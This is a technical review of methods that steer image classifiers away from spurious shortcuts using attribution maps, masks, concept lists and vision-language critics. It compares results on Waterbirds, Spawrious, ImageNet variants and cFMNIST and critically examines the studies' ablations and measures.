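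| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 39.6 ± 2.6 | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| DANN | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 85.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 2.2 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
| Group DRO | 63.8 ± 3.5 | 86.0 ± 1.2 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |
| eX2L, MAE | 67.6 ± 1.4 | 87.5 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 2.0 | 88.1 ± 1.1 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |
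| eX2L, cosine | 66.2 ± 1.0 | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 84.1 ± 1.6 | 87.7 ± 1.0 | 64.3 ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 65.1 ± 2.1 | 86.9 ± 0.6 | 83.3 ± 1.0 | 81.8 ± 2.1 | 54.1 ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, SSIM | 65.9 ± 2.1 | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 80.9 ± 2.7 | 86.0 ± 2.4 | 46.1 ± 11.9 |
| eX2L, Jensen-Shannon | 66.9 ± 2.3 | 85.1 ± 2.3 | 84.1 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 2.5 | 38.0 ± 36.1 |

On the hardest Spawrious setting, the MAE version leads DANN by 10.9 points and group DRO by 11.9. With three seeds per method, these leads are only about 1.5 and 2.3 standard errors, so chance could account for much of them. The choice of similarity function matters as much as the method. Soft Dice, SSIM and the Jensen-Shannon distance all did worse than ERM. The Jensen-Shannon version had a standard deviation of 36.1 over three runs, so at least one run scored below 18%, which is worse than guessing among four breeds.

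The preliminary runs, which covered only Waterbirds and the coloured digits, did not predict this ranking. The Jensen-Shannon distance had the best validation score on the digits, so a user who followed the same procedure could have chosen it, but it came last on the hardest Spawrious setting.

The advantage is small or absent elsewhere. Group DRO leads on the easy Spawrious setting, and the MAE version leads by 1.5 points on Waterbirds. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled as blond or non-blond, with gender as the confounder, and there the best versions of eX2L only tie with group DRO. Medina and colleagues explain that the cues for hair colour and gender overlap in the image, so a strict penalty such as MAE also discourages the classifier from making legitimate use of the hair. They recommend choosing the similarity function to suit the shape of the confounder.

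They also repeated the hardest Spawrious experiment with two other networks. With ConvNeXt-Base, a larger modern network, eX2L reached 50.4%, group DRO 47.7% and ERM 34.4%. eX2L's lead over group DRO shrank to 2.8 points, and all three methods scored lower than with the ResNet-50. With AlexNet, a much older network, all three stayed below 4%. Guessing would give 25%, so scores this low suggest the AlexNet models were systematically using the background. Medina and colleagues attribute these failures to AlexNet's limited capacity and imprecise heat maps.

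Baseline accuracies in this setting vary greatly between studies. When Lynch and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, ERM had an average accuracy of 58.7%, and CORAL, which aligns the statistics of the features across environments, reached 68.0%. In the eX2L experiments, ERM reached 77.4%, slightly above CORAL's 76.7%. The difference in ERM's average accuracy between the two studies is almost four times eX2L's gain over ERM. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, also found that the best methods on one benchmark for spurious correlations can do poorly on another.

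### Whether the penalty or the sampling causes the gain

eX2L differs from ERM in both its map penalty and its balanced sampling. Four kinds of training run would separate their effects. On Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for three of them, with the figures for the cosine version taken from the preliminary runs.

| Sampling | No map penalty | Cosine map penalty |
|---|---|---|
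| Random | 23.7% (ERM, test) | 18.1% (validation) |
| Group-balanced | not reported | 85.7% (validation) |

Without balanced sampling, the cosine version does no better than ERM, and the versions that use other similarity functions lose accuracy too. The MAE version has the highest accuracy of any version on Waterbirds with random sampling, but it still falls from 85.7% to 53.4%.

These runs show that eX2L needs balanced sampling, but they don't show that it needs the map penalty, because there is no control run with balanced sampling and no penalty. The nearest substitute is group DRO, which also uses balanced sampling and has no map penalty. Its worst-group test accuracy was 86.0%, against 85.7% for the cosine version of eX2L and 87.5% for the MAE version. Earlier work by Idrissi and colleagues, which Lynch and colleagues cite, found that balancing the classes alone removes most of the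 difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. The penalty may therefore contribute very little on these datasets.

Inadequate training may also exaggerate the effect of sampling. Medina and colleagues rearranged Waterbirds into two environments in which waterbirds on land make up 8.3% and 6.0% of the images, compared with 1.2% in the original training set. This should have made the task easier for ERM, but its worst-group accuracy was far below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured. With random sampling, the cosine version reached only 15.0% accuracy on the worst group of its training images. A ResNet-50 can fit all of these images, so the low accuracy suggests that training ended too early or progressed too slowly.

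The hardest Spawrious setting provides better evidence for the penalty. Its training groups are equal in size, so random sampling is already approximately balanced, and ERM is close to the missing control. The MAE version scores 66.3%, 11.4 points above ERM's 54.9%, on the one dataset where balancing cannot remove the shortcut.

Other differences could still explain part of this gain. For every dataset except the digits, tuning covered learning rates up to 0.0032 for eX2L's label network, but only up to 0.00032 for ERM and group DRO. The 66.3% is also the best test result among five versions. A fair comparison would give ERM the same range of learning rates and fix the similarity function in advance.

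### Why a spatial penalty might help on coloured digits

The success on the coloured digits, known as CMNIST, is surprising because the method separates regions of an image, and a digit's colour and shape share the same pixels. The label indicates whether a handwritten digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and the confounder is the digit's colour, red or green. The MAE version had a worst-group accuracy of 67.6%, close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would achieve with this label noise.

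Balanced sampling explains most of the result, even without the heat maps. In the original training data, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Balanced sampling makes every combination of label and colour equally common, so colour agrees with the label only half the time. Shape still agrees 75% of the time, so the best rule now uses shape.

The preliminary runs fit this explanation. The eleven versions of eX2L had worst-group validation accuracies of 0% to 22.4% with random sampling and 55.2% to 67.8% with balanced sampling. On the test set, Group DRO reached 63.8% without a map penalty, and DANN reached 66.4% with environment labels. The MAE version of eX2L beat DANN by 1.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method.

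The penalty could still have some effect. A colour network can identify red or green from a single stroke, so its heat map could cover only one part of the digit, leaving the other strokes to the label network. But those strokes are the same colour, so the label network could use them to identify the colour without the maps overlapping. Medina and colleagues' example maps highlight the edges of the digits, which also reveal the colour.

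The penalty might also help as general regularisation, unrelated to separating colour from shape. In the RSC experiments, even muting features at random raised accuracy slightly. A balanced run without the penalty would show whether the penalty produces any gain on the digits.

### What the representation measurements show

Medina and colleagues also looked for signs of the confounder in the representations. Their main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of representations $P$ and $Q$. It applies a function $\psi$ to every representation $z$ and compares the averages:

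$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\psi(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\psi(z)]\,\big\rVert$$

Medina and colleagues used the linear version, in which $\psi(z)=z$. For the Waterbirds confounder, it measures how far the average representation of images with land backgrounds is from the average for images with water backgrounds. The divergence was 143.9 for ERM, 128.4 for group DRO and 20.2 for eX2L. They conclude that eX2L has probably discarded the confounder's signal.

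A representation can still reveal the background even when its averages for land and water differ only slightly. Suppose one unit is always 0 for land backgrounds and is +3 or −3 equally often for water. Both averages are 0, so the linear MMD is zero, but a classifier could recover the background every time by checking whether the unit is 0.

The measure also depends on the scale of the representation. Suppose a unit's values in one network are normally distributed, with averages of 0 for land and 10 for water and a standard deviation of 10 for each. A threshold halfway between the averages identifies the background correctly 69% of the time. If the averages in another network are 0 and 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the distance is five times smaller, but the halfway threshold is correct 98% of the time. The figures 143.9 and 20.2 come from different networks, so without the spread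 of the values they do not show which network contains more information about the background.

Comparing divergences within the eX2L network avoids the problem of scale. The background's divergence of 20.2 is only 0.6% of the 3,599 between waterbirds and landbirds. This suggests that the background influences the network's answer much less than the bird does. There may still be a weak background signal that a new last layer could amplify, as in the toy network.

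The plots have similar limits. UMAP, which produced them, reduces each representation to a point in the plane and tries to keep similar representations close together. Images with the same background form visible clusters under ERM and group DRO, but the backgrounds mix under eX2L. With eX2L, the background therefore no longer determines which points lie close together, but a signal too weak to affect their positions could remain. Training a new classifier to predict the background from the frozen representation would test for such a signal more directly.

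Lower divergence also improved accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's confounder divergence was more than six times eX2L's, but even the best version of eX2L was only 1.5 points more accurate on the worst group. A network can be robust without removing the background signal from its representation, because its last layer can ignore that signal.

On the hardest Spawrious setting, Medina and colleagues instead measured the divergence between environments, which was 2.8 for eX2L, 3.6 for DANN and 19.1 for ERM. This measure cannot detect the main shortcut. In both training environments and in the test data, half the images have a beach or snow background and the other half have a mountain or desert background. A representation that encoded only this distinction would have the same average in all three, and so a divergence of zero, even though a network using it would get the breed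 wrong on every test image.

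## Guidance from masks, text and concepts

eX2L needs a second network to locate the confounder. Other methods train a single classifier and tell it directly where its evidence should lie. The instruction can come from a person with a drawing tool, a segmentation model, a piece of text or even the classifier's own maps for other classes. Whatever supplies the instruction also decides which features count as intended, so its mistakes become part of the training target.

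### Hand-drawn masks and their first replacements

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced Right for the Right Reasons (RRR). A person marks the irrelevant pixels in each training image, and training penalises the network if small changes to those pixels would alter its predictions. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, build on this loss. Without its optional penalty on large weights, it is

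$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_{n,i}\Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss over images $n$ and classes $k$, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second sum, $x_{ni}$ is the value of pixel $i$, and the mask $A_{ni}$ is 1 if that pixel is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is an input gradient, which measures the model's sensitivity to a pixel.

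A network can reduce this penalty by becoming less certain while relying on the background as much as before, and only the classification loss discourages this. In the earlier classifier with one bird cue and one background cue, suppose the mask marks the background cue, whose weight $w_g$ is 3. With two classes and a probability $p$ for "waterbird", the derivative is $w_g(1-2p)$, and at $p=0.95$ its square is 7.29. Cutting $w_g$ to 1 at the same probability lowers the penalty to 0.81, but leaving $w_g$ at 3 and reducing $p$ to 0.6 lowers it further, to 0.36.

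Drawing a mask for every image is slow, so Causal Feature Alignment uses masks for only a subset of the images. GALS replaces hand-drawn masks with attention maps derived from language, and SupER relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

### Concepts in place of whole objects

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) argues that even a perfect outline is poor guidance, because it treats every part of a bird alike, although the beak and wings may identify the bird better than other parts, and it excludes surroundings that could be useful evidence. The paper's method, CFT, instead uses the regions of several named concepts. It is mainly for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and use attention layers to mix information between tokens.

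GPT-4o-mini, a language model, first proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. Grounded-SAM, which finds and outlines whatever a text prompt describes, then searches 30 images of the class for each attribute. CFT keeps the attributes that Grounded-SAM finds in at least 15% of those images. A second filter requires a class's concept regions to overlap the object's outline with an average IoU of at least 20%, but it removed nothing. This procedure left 1,852 concepts for 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, just under four per class. Grounded-SAM marks these concepts in every training image, and the marked regions together form the mask.

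The intended features are therefore whatever the language model lists and the segmentation model can find. The list may include surroundings. Elisha and colleagues mention a branch and water as possible evidence for a lorikeet and a duck, respectively. Water would probably pass the filters, because most photographs of ducks contain it and the overlap test is applied to a class's concepts together rather than separately. On Waterbirds, a mask that included the lake would teach the network to use the background as a shortcut.

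### Why CFT uses AttnLRP

CFT compares the mask with a map from AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. The method starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the layers. At each attention layer, it divides the relevance $\Phi_j$ of a token $j$ among the tokens $i$ of the layer below, in proportion to the attention weights $a_{ij}$ that connect them:

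$$\Phi_i^{(\ell-1)}=\sum_j\frac{a_{ij}\,\Phi_j^{(\ell)}}{\sum_k a_{kj}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a token has a relevance of 6 and connects to three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, those tokens receive 3, 1.8 and 1.2, so the total stays at 6.

Elisha and colleagues chose AttnLRP because earlier studies had found input gradients to be unstable or unfaithful in vision transformers. They also argue that a map must be faithful to the prediction if its total equals the class score, but such a map can still assign the score to the wrong features. In the toy network, a map with all six units on the bird would add up to the score, even though four of those units came from the water.

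Their experiments favour AttnLRP, though they compare it with three other attribution methods and not with plain input gradients. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard ImageNet models misclassify, a transformer called ViT-B scored about 16% before fine-tuning, 25.9% after fine-tuning with Grad-CAM and 27.8% with AttnLRP, so Grad-CAM produced most of the gain. The difference between the two methods was larger on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks, cartoons and sculptures. There the model scored 48.5% with AttnLRP and 43.3% with Grad-CAM.

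### What the loss rewards and penalises

With $S$ for the cells inside the mask, $\bar S$ for those outside it and relevance values $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1, the two map terms are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

CFT uses one term to reward high relevance in every concept cell and a second to penalise relevance everywhere else. A cell outside the mask adds 2.30 to the second term if its relevance is 0.9, but 0.11 if its relevance is 0.1. CFT gives the second term more than twice the weight of the first. If Grounded-SAM finds none of a class's concepts in an image, the mask is empty and the second term penalises relevance across the whole image, including the object.

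A third term, the consistency loss, trains the network to predict the class to which it already assigns the highest probability. This keeps accuracy from collapsing while the maps change, but it also reinforces wrong answers, including those based on a shortcut. Elisha and colleagues removed or replaced each term in turn and measured the accuracy of ViT-B. ObjectNet, in the last column, contains images of objects with controlled backgrounds, poses and viewpoints.

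| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Full CFT loss | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% |
| No reward inside the mask | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% |
| No penalty outside the mask | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| No consistency loss | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% |
| True labels in the consistency loss | 82.6% | 21.4% | 41.6% |

On ImageNet-A, the reward for concept regions contributes nothing measurable, and the penalty on the rest of the image accounts for much of the gain. On ObjectNet, either map term alone is almost as good as both. Perhaps the two terms are interchangeable there, or perhaps the consistency loss produces much of the gain. A run with only the consistency loss would help distinguish these explanations, but the published ablation doesn't include one. The map terms do have some effect of their own, since they still raised accuracy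 on ObjectNet by 4.5 points without the consistency loss.

Elisha and colleagues also observe that without the consistency loss, the maps come to closely resemble the object outlines, but accuracy drops. The network can therefore satisfy the map terms without classifying better.

### Results on the robustness benchmarks

CFT fine-tunes on only 1,500 images, three from each of the 500 classes, which need no manual annotation. The concept filter needs more images, 30 per class or 15,000 in total.

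To test whether concepts improve on masks of the whole object, Elisha and colleagues trained the same networks with the same loss on such masks. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set of ordinary photographs, and SI-Score is a synthetic benchmark that varies an object's location, rotation or size.

| Benchmark | Before | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
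| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.1% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| SI-Score, location | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The gains are large where backgrounds or positions vary and small for artworks and sketches, which often have plain backgrounds. This fits the idea that CFT reduces reliance on the background. But object masks achieve about 80% of the gain on ImageNet-A and over 90% on ObjectNet, so the finer detail of the concepts adds little on these benchmarks. Concepts have a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where object masks lower accuracy and concept masks raise it. This may be because concept masks can include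 helpful context, such as the water around a duck.

The 500 classes left out of fine-tuning benefited too. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the classes in the training set and by 8.0 points for the others. Elisha and colleagues see this as evidence of better reasoning in general. It also suggests that the particular concepts matter less than a general shift away from the background, because the network received no concepts for the omitted classes.

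These comparisons are reliable only within a single experiment. In the paper's main results, ViT-B reaches 54.3% on ObjectNet after CFT, 12 points above the figure in the mask comparison. The main figure is an average over five random choices of training classes, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so random variation in the choice of classes cannot explain the difference.

CFT also made the maps more plausible, but a larger improvement in the maps did not mean a larger gain in accuracy. The overlap between maps and object outlines rose by 5.3 points for ViT-B and 12.5 points for another transformer, DeiT-III. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by about 8 points for ViT-B and 7 for DeiT-III.

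### A vision-language model as critic

CFT's masks do not depend on the evidence that the classifier uses. LVLM-VA, developed by Koebler and colleagues, starts from that evidence and uses a large vision-language model (LVLM) to criticise it.

The method first picks the training images on which the classifier is most certain, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than intended features and therefore produce confident predictions. In a set of knee X-rays where the spurious feature was an L or R hospital tag, 56% of the selected images contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection. The attribution method DeepLIFT-SHAP then estimates each pixel's contribution to the class score, and a clustering algorithm groups the positive contributions into regions (seven in the medical experiments).

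The LVLM, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the image, the regions and a short description of the class. It generates an explanation of what each region covers and whether that is relevant. A language model then converts the explanation into a yes or no for each region. The rejected regions form the mask $A$ in the RRR loss, and the classifier trains further on a mixture of these images and ordinary ones.

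People still decide which features are intended. The prompts describe the classes and identify the spurious features, which are the letters in the X-rays and adhesive bandages in a set of skin photographs. The LVLM's task is to find these features. For the skin photographs, it also rejects any region that does not cover the lesion, which can remove spurious features that nobody described, such as shadows.

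Koebler and colleagues built training sets in which half of the healthy knees had tags but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. Half of the 1,800 benign skin lesions appeared with bandages, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. They compared LVLM-VA with several methods that balance the groups or reweight the data. Of these, subsampling, which discards images until all groups are as small as the smallest, raised worst-group accuracy the most. The figures are averages over seven runs, except those for the original network.

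| Method | Knee, group average | Knee, worst group | Skin, group average | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
| Subsampling | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |

LVLM-VA raised worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy or needing group labels. However, its worst-group accuracies of 19.1% and 44.6% remain below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the shortcut still dominates many decisions. Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy more on both datasets, but lowered average accuracy by about ten points. On the skin dataset, it can keep only ten images from each group, or 40 of 3,600.

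In a test on handwritten digits, the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Each digit had a grey patch in one corner whose shade identified the digit in training but was random at test time. Accuracy and the agreement between maps and digits improved as $\lambda$ increased towards 100,000, where they came close to the results with perfect masks. Beyond that, the classification loss became negligible relative to the penalty, and accuracy collapsed.

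### Borrowing maps from frequent classes

In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train networks without masks or text, on datasets where a few classes have many images and most have few. A network that sees only a handful of speedboats, all at sea, may learn to recognise the sea instead of the boats. Frequent classes appear against more varied backgrounds, so Wan and colleagues expect the maps for these classes to lie more reliably on the object.

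For each training image of a rare class, their method SRCD takes the three frequent classes that the network considers most probable and computes a class activation map for each. All three classes are wrong for this image, but their maps may still show where the object is. SRCD averages the maps into a target $\bar M_T$, and training pulls the map for the correct class, $\bar M_y$, towards it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{map}}=\frac{100}{n_y}\,\lVert\bar M_y-\bar M_T\rVert_2^2$$

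Each map sums to 1, and $n_y$ is the number of training images in the class. A class with five images gets a weight of 20. Classes with 100 or more images count as frequent and have no map loss.

Wan and colleagues give smooth, concentrated maps more weight in the average. They score each map by its concentration, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single cell, minus the sum of squared differences between neighbouring cells. On a 7 by 7 grid, an even 3 by 3 patch has a concentration of 0.67 and a sum of squared differences of 0.15, so it scores 0.52. Away from the image border, the patch gets this score whether it covers the boat or a piece of sea. The method therefore defines the intended features from the network's existing maps, weighted by shape, and uses no outside source to correct them if the network also relies on shortcuts for the frequent classes.

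Wan and colleagues prove that minimising this loss moves the share of heat on the background towards the target's share. The proof assumes that training can change the heat map freely, and it doesn't cover the network's decision. Minimising the loss can also increase the background's share. For example, if the target had 80% of its heat on the sea, a map with 50% there would move towards 80%. Because the maps of frequent classes may be unreliable early in training, they switch the map loss on only late in training.

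In Wan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on rare classes usually rose by one to four percentage points. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, adding SRCD raised accuracy from 36.3% to 39.6% for one existing method and from 72.8% to 75.2% for a fine-tuned CLIP model. They also checked the maps against object outlines in photographs from Pascal VOC. The ratio of heat on the object to heat on the background rose from 0.85 to 1.56, and accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.2%.

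The VOC network was another fine-tuned CLIP model. For such models, the paper's appendix describes detaching the activations before computing the maps, so the map loss can adjust the last layer's weights but doesn't directly affect the representation. If the VOC experiment did this, the maps could have improved while the background signal remained in the representation.

### What the sources cost and how they fail

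| Source | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human masks | a drawing for every image, or for a subset | experts may recognise a pattern without being able to say where it is |
| Automatic segmentation | computation only | one segment can contain both the object and the spurious feature |
| Text | a description of each class and LVLM calls for 256 to 1,024 images | the LVLM misjudges a region |
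| Concepts | a language model's list and 15,000 images to check it | the list includes context, or names things too abstract or too small to find |
| Maps of frequent classes | 15% more training time in one test | a compact piece of background passes as an object |

For everyday objects, automatic masks work almost as well as human ones. RobustViT, a forerunner of CFT that uses object masks, raised the accuracy of ViT-B on the rotation part of SI-Score from 40.3% to 51.7% with human masks and to 50.3% with automatic ones. Elisha and colleagues likewise report nearly the same results when Grounded-SAM outlined the object from its class name alone. They warn that specialised fields such as medical imaging are harder, because a general language model may not supply the right concepts.

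Segmentation can fail even when the judgement about each region is right. On the knee X-rays, Koebler and colleagues replaced their own regions with those from a general segmentation model, which often put the hospital tag and part of the knee in one segment. The LVLM's verdicts were correct 87% of the time with either segmentation, but the gain in worst-group accuracy fell from 16 to 11 points.

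Less accurate verdicts also reduced the gain. With GPT-5, whose verdicts were all correct, worst-group accuracy on the knees rose by 20 points. With GPT-4o-mini, which was correct only 42% of the time, it still rose by 9. The paper defines the accuracy of verdicts in two ways, as the share of rejected regions that contain a tag and as the share of regions with a tag that the LVLM rejects. Under the second definition, GPT-4o-mini mostly overlooked tags, which would weaken the guidance without misdirecting it. The 9-point gain therefore does not show that the method still works when masks cover the intended feature.

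Changing the concepts in CFT also had a moderate effect. Stricter filters cut the number of concepts from 1,852 to 694 and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 27.9% to 24.6%. Looser filters raised the number to 2,435 and lowered accuracy to 25.1%, which Elisha and colleagues attribute to noise. But accuracy was 26.0% with no filter, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Every version stayed far above the original 16%. Elisha and colleagues did not train on random masks or on masks from the wrong images, so their results do not show how much of the gain depends on marking the right region.

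Wan and colleagues came closer to such a test by replacing their usual targets, the maps of frequent classes, with a fixed mask at the centre of the image. On a version of CIFAR-100 with uneven class sizes, the fixed mask lowered accuracy on the rarest classes from 31.9% to 28.7%, while the usual targets raised it to 35.5%. An arbitrary target can therefore reduce accuracy, and a map loss does not help merely by adding a constraint to training.

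The target can also come from a dissimilar class. For 32% of the rare-class images in iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the maps came from frequent classes biologically unrelated to the correct class. SRCD still raised accuracy on those images from 67.3% to 69.9%. All the maps come from the same picture and activations, so even the map for an unrelated animal can mark where the pictured animal is.

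## A controlled test of whether guided models change their decisions

When guidance from masks or text improves both the maps and the accuracy, the network may have switched to the intended feature, or the two improvements may have separate causes. Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset to help distinguish these cases. They added the spurious features themselves, so they could test a trained network with only the object or only the spurious feature present and record its predictions.

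### Clothes on unrelated photographs

Each image in the dataset, cFMNIST, shows an item from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The background is a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles. The network has to assign the item to one of ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues gave each item a random size, angle and position, and made its mask by marking every pixel of the item above a brightness threshold.

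Each version of the dataset contains one planted spurious feature: a coloured patch, the type of background photograph, or a colour cast that tints the whole image. This feature matches the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, depending on the version. With ten classes, random matching would give 10%. One test set keeps the training correlation. In the other, the shifted test set, the spurious feature is random, and accuracy on this set is the study's measure of robustness.

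The study covers two architectures, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet.

### Four ways to use a mask

The training objectives come from *VisFIS*, a method that Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) developed for networks that answer questions about images. Each objective adds one term, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary classification loss. Two of them change the images:

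$$\mathcal L_{\text{Suff}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{Unc}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_u),\text{uniform}\big)$$

Sufficiency trains the network $f$ to give the correct label $y$ for $x_e$, a copy of the image that keeps the object and replaces everything else with the dataset's mean colour. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, so Sufficiency is a form of data augmentation. Uncertainty uses $x_u$, a copy in which a circle hides the object. Its loss measures how far the network's output is from giving all ten classes the same probability.

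The other two objectives constrain the attribution map $\xi$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Inv}}=\lVert \xi\odot(1-\tilde E)\rVert_1,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{Align}}=1-\cos(\xi,\tilde E)$$

The map is the absolute input gradient for the correct class, scaled to sum to 1, and the mask $\tilde E$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The Invariance loss is the share of attribution that falls outside the object. The Alignment loss also depends on how the attribution is spread within the object. If the object fills two cells and all the attribution falls on one of them, the Invariance loss is 0, but the Alignment loss is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

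In the earlier classifier with a bird cue and a background cue, the two image-based objectives change different weights. The sufficiency objective sets the background cue to zero in every image, so training can lower this loss only by raising the bird cue's weight. The uncertainty objective sets the bird cue to zero and pushes the background cue's weight towards zero.

A deep network could satisfy both objectives in other ways. It could learn to give equal probabilities whenever it detects a blank circle, use the object only when the background is blank, and still rely on the shortcut in ordinary images. Only a test on ordinary images with a misleading shortcut would reveal this.

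Scaling the map closes one loophole in the RRR loss, because a network can no longer lower the share of attribution outside the mask just by becoming less certain. But as with eX2L's rescaled maps, the network can still lower that share by becoming more sensitive to the object without becoming less sensitive to the background.

### Foreground preference

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on foreground-only and shortcut-only images. The foreground-only images show the item on a plain background. The shortcut-only images show the patch or the tint on a plain background, or the photograph with a blank where the item was. Foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

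$$\Phi=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{foreground}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network that scores 50% on the foreground-only images and 90% on the shortcut-only images has a preference of −40 points. If training changes the scores to 65% and 70%, the preference rises to −5. If the scores instead fall to 30% and 50%, the preference still rises, to −20, even though the network recognises fewer items. The study therefore reports both accuracies along with the difference.

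Even the two accuracies do not show which cue the classifier follows when the cues conflict. Suppose the two-cue classifier has weights of 4 for the bird and 1 for the background. It gets every image right with either cue alone, so its preference is 0. Swapping the weights leaves both accuracies and the preference unchanged, but the classifier then gets every waterbird on land wrong. Accuracy on the shifted test set distinguishes the two weightings because the cues usually conflict there.

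### Effects on robustness and reliance

Training on masked images produced the clearest gains in robustness, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Constraining the attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points.

Before guidance, the ResNet-18 relied more on the patch than on the item at every correlation strength, even when the patch matched the class only half the time. When the spurious feature was a background or a colour cast, the model relied mostly on the item at the lowest correlation and increasingly on the spurious feature as the correlation rose.

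Sufficiency most consistently shifted the models' reliance from the shortcut toward the foreground. When the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background, Sufficiency raised foreground-only accuracy and made shortcut-only accuracy less dominant. Uncertainty sometimes lowered shortcut-only accuracy, but often lowered foreground-only accuracy too. Invariance and Alignment helped in some settings, but their effects were smaller and less consistent.

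The reliance test favours Sufficiency, which trains on the same kind of foreground-only images that the test uses. A network could do well on these images by treating blank backgrounds as a special case, without changing how it handles ordinary images. The gains on the shifted test set are better evidence. Its images have ordinary backgrounds, so the gains show that the network applies at least part of what it learned from masked images to ordinary ones.

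Dembinsky and colleagues also combined all four objectives and called the result VisFIS*. It sometimes greatly reduced reliance on patches and backgrounds, but these reductions did not always bring the largest gain in robustness. They reused the weight chosen for each objective separately, so searching for the weights jointly might have produced better results.

### Why colour casts resist correction

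None of the objectives corrected colour casts reliably. A tint affects the item as well as its surroundings, so it remains in the foreground-only image. In the two-cue classifier, masking would leave both cues in place, so training could lower the Sufficiency loss by raising either cue's weight.

Like eX2L with coloured digits, the attribution objectives can miss a network's reliance on tint, because the network can detect the tint in the item's own pixels, inside the mask.

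*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) compares methods on two sets of handwritten digits. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch near the edge of the image indicates the digit. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the test set reverses the assignment. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Patch shortcut | Colour shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8% | 0.1% |
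| RRR | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Concept distillation | 98.9% | 50.9% |
| CAM alignment | 96.2% | 64.9% |

RRR nearly eliminates the patch shortcut but has no effect on the colour shortcut. Concept distillation uses sample images of a concept instead of a mask, so its guidance need not specify a location in the image.

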